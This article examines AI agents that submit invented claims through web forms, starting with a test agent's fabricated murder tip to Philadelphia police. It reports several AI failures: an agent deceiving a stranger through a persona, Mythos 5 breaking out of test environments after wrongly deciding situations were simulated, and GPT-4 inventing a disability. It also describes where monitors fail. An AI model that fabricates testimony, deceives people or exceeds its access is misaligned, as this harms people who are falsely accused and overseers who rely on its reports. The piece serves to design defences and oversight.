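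These honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude may write a lying character in a story. If Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the Philadelphia tip, writing it was within the rules, but sending it to the police broke them.

Lena Brandt's comments depart much further from the constitution, because the agent planned them to mislead a particular reader. But they may not have broken the rule against denying being an AI. Demir assumed that he was arguing with a person, and there is no report that he asked whether he was. The rule rarely protects strangers, because they seldom have a reason to ask.

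Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 drew that conclusion repeatedly, on poor grounds.

Neither case is a clean test of training on Anthropic's constitution. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution. The constitution covers models on general release, and Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners.

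OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency among five values. It describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. An agent's claim to a stranger that it is human, or that it witnessed a crime, is hard to reconcile with the honesty value. But the stranger gives the agent no instructions, so an operator shouldn't assume that an agent focused on its user's wishes will give the stranger's interests enough weight.

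GPT-4 clearly departed from that standard when it invented a vision impairment, although that test took place more than three years before the new text. GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions in the UK test also came before it. Newer tests are needed to measure how well models follow the revised document.

### Sort forms by what the recipient may do

If an agent is allowed to submit only some forms, it makes more sense to sort them by what the recipient might do with the answer. Sorting by what a form asks for works badly. The Philadelphia form accepted a tip without a name, password or card number, so a program looking for sensitive fields would have rated it as harmless.

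| What may follow | Examples | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only software uses it | Site search, price filter | Allow |
| Someone answers or files it | Question to a shop, bug report | Allow on sites the operator has chosen, and read a sample |
| Someone counts it or publishes it | Review, survey, comment to a regulator | A person approves each one |
| Someone may investigate, treat, pay or punish a person | Police tip, visa application, message to a clinic | Block in tests; otherwise a person approves each one and checks its source |

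When the agent or its software can't tell what kind of form it is dealing with, it should apply the strictest default. For example, a message sent through a "contact us" box on a hospital's website may go to the gift shop or to a nurse.

### Have a person approve the sensitive ones

The approver should see the exact text, the recipient's name and the source of every factual claim. If an approver had asked who the "I" in the Philadelphia tip was, nobody could have answered, and the tip would not have been sent. If the agent changes even one word after approval, it should have to ask again.

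Human approval stops working when there are too many submissions to review. At two minutes each, 1,000 submissions take about 33 hours, and a person who has approved 300 harmless ones will probably not read the next one closely. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn. Its automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Operators should therefore require approval only for submissions that could really hurt someone.

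### Watch the run while it happens

An operator can't take back a tip once the police have it, so the most useful monitor acts before the agent submits it. In August, Anthropic described a classifier of this kind. When a model tries to probe or break out of its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

That design is suited to catching break-ins, but it would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip even if it had been running in July, because Anthropic had deliberately given that agent internet access and the agent didn't try to break out of anything.

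To catch invented testimony, the monitor picks out each claim of first-hand knowledge in the draft and looks for its source in the transcript. "Two tests fail" has a source if the agent ran the tests, but "I recall seeing someone" has none when the transcript contains only instructions and a web page. The comparison would also catch an invented detail, such as a grey jacket, that an agent adds to a real neighbour's account. A persona in the operator's instructions must not count as a source, because an agent told to be a nurse would then pass the check every time.

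The monitor should also judge the draft before reading the agent's explanation of it. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the worst Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour. All of these results are about hacking, so they are only weak evidence of how well monitors would catch false tips.

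### Search the old transcripts

Live monitors miss some false submissions, and older runs may have had no monitor. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of finished transcripts. An operator that reviews a random 5 per cent of transcripts will miss a single false tip 19 times out of 20.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to search every relevant transcript. Its first scan, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found that set in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent research group that was to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

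Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

If the Philadelphia transcript was in the collection, it should have been among those 9.2 million, because it contained the address of a police website. The review is more likely to have missed it, since a reviewer looking for unauthorised access would see only an ordinary use of a public form. The reviewer could also have noticed the tip and correctly rated it less serious than a break-in, which would be consistent with Anthropic's report of no further cases of similar or worse severity.

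The scan found all four known break-ins again. This is a useful but small check, because a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. It is also no evidence that the scan can find false tips. An operator can test a search for false tips by hiding 100 invented submissions among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

An operator searching for false submissions should start with everything the agent sent by form, email, post or upload. The operator can then compare each first-hand claim with its source, as the live monitor does, and pass the unsupported ones to a person, starting with those sent to police, clinics and government offices. This takes much less work than reading 9.2 million transcripts, as long as the operator's software records each submission separately.

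### Switching off the internet

Anthropic took a blunter measure in October, when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is meant to last until the company confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported the suspension on 12 October, and by 5 December there was no public sign that Anthropic had lifted it. According to Anthropic, the UK institute has also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

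The suspension should prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia test while it lasts. When it can safely end depends on what "reliably" means, since a monitor that catches 95 per cent of invented tips would still let through ten out of 200.

The suspension doesn't cover agents that customers run. Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Customers' agents use those skills to fill in forms, so customers still need their own limits.

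### Tell the recipient

Existing and proposed reporting duties are poorly suited to false tips. The White House's new requirement covers security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the EU requires reports of serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. A false tip sent through an open form doesn't get around any security control, and a tip that nobody reads may not count as serious.

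The Next Web also points out that these duties begin only when the company knows. An operator that rarely looks at its logs can therefore comply with all of them, and in Philadelphia the 72 days before discovery were most of the delay. A better standard would have two deadlines. The operator would check everything its agents sent to police, clinics and government offices within a week of sending. Once it found a probable false submission, it would follow a timetable like this one:

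| Deadline after discovery | Whom to tell | What to tell them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately, by phone | The office that would act on the submission, if the text could point to a real person | That the account is probably invented, and where to find it |
| 24 hours | That office, in every case | The exact text, when and where the agent sent it, and a request to keep it but not act on it |
| 7 days | That office, the website's owner and the model's developer | The agent's instructions, the relevant part of the transcript, and whether the agent sent anything else |
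| When the operator knows the cause | The same people, and normally the public | The cause, and what the operator has changed |

The first written notice can be very short. For Philadelphia, it could have read:

> At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, an AI agent we run sent the tip below through your website. We have found no one who saw what the tip describes. Please keep your copy, mark it as unreliable and do not act on it. We are checking whether the agent sent you anything else and will write again within a week.

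The operator should notify the police without waiting to be certain that the tip is false. An early notice may be wrong, because a real user may have seen someone and the operator may not have found the message yet. The operator should therefore ask the police to mark the tip rather than delete it, and can tell them if it later finds the witness.

A criminal could also send the police a false notice, pretending to be an AI company and asking them to ignore a genuine tip. The police should therefore call the company on a number they have looked up themselves. They should also check that the notice contains details of the tip that only its sender is likely to know, such as the exact wording and which fields were blank.

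Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved in its October cases and briefed the White House. The detectives need to be told even if the White House has been, because they are the ones who might act on the tip.

### What the limits cost

All of these measures also hinder honest work. Researchers who can't test agents on the live web will learn less about how agents behave there. Copies of websites go out of date, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is using a copy. Human approval is slow, and the operator has to pay for it.

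A complete block on submissions does the most serious harm to real witnesses. Suppose a woman who reads little English sees a man run from a house and asks her agent to tell the police. Under the block, the agent can't send her account. If people ask an operator's agents to relay 1,000 tips a year and the agents invent two more, the block stops the two false tips, but also 1,000 from people who may have seen something.

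The agent could instead write the account and leave her to submit it. That is a small inconvenience for many people, but someone who can't see the screen or manage the form may never get her account to the police.

The witness herself is the best person to approve the tip. The agent can read the draft back to her in her own language, ask whether she saw everything in it, and send it only if she agrees. She would notice if the draft included a grey jacket she had never mentioned, but an employee of the operator would not. No employee would have to read the tip or learn her name, although the operator would still have to protect the transcript, which would contain her account.
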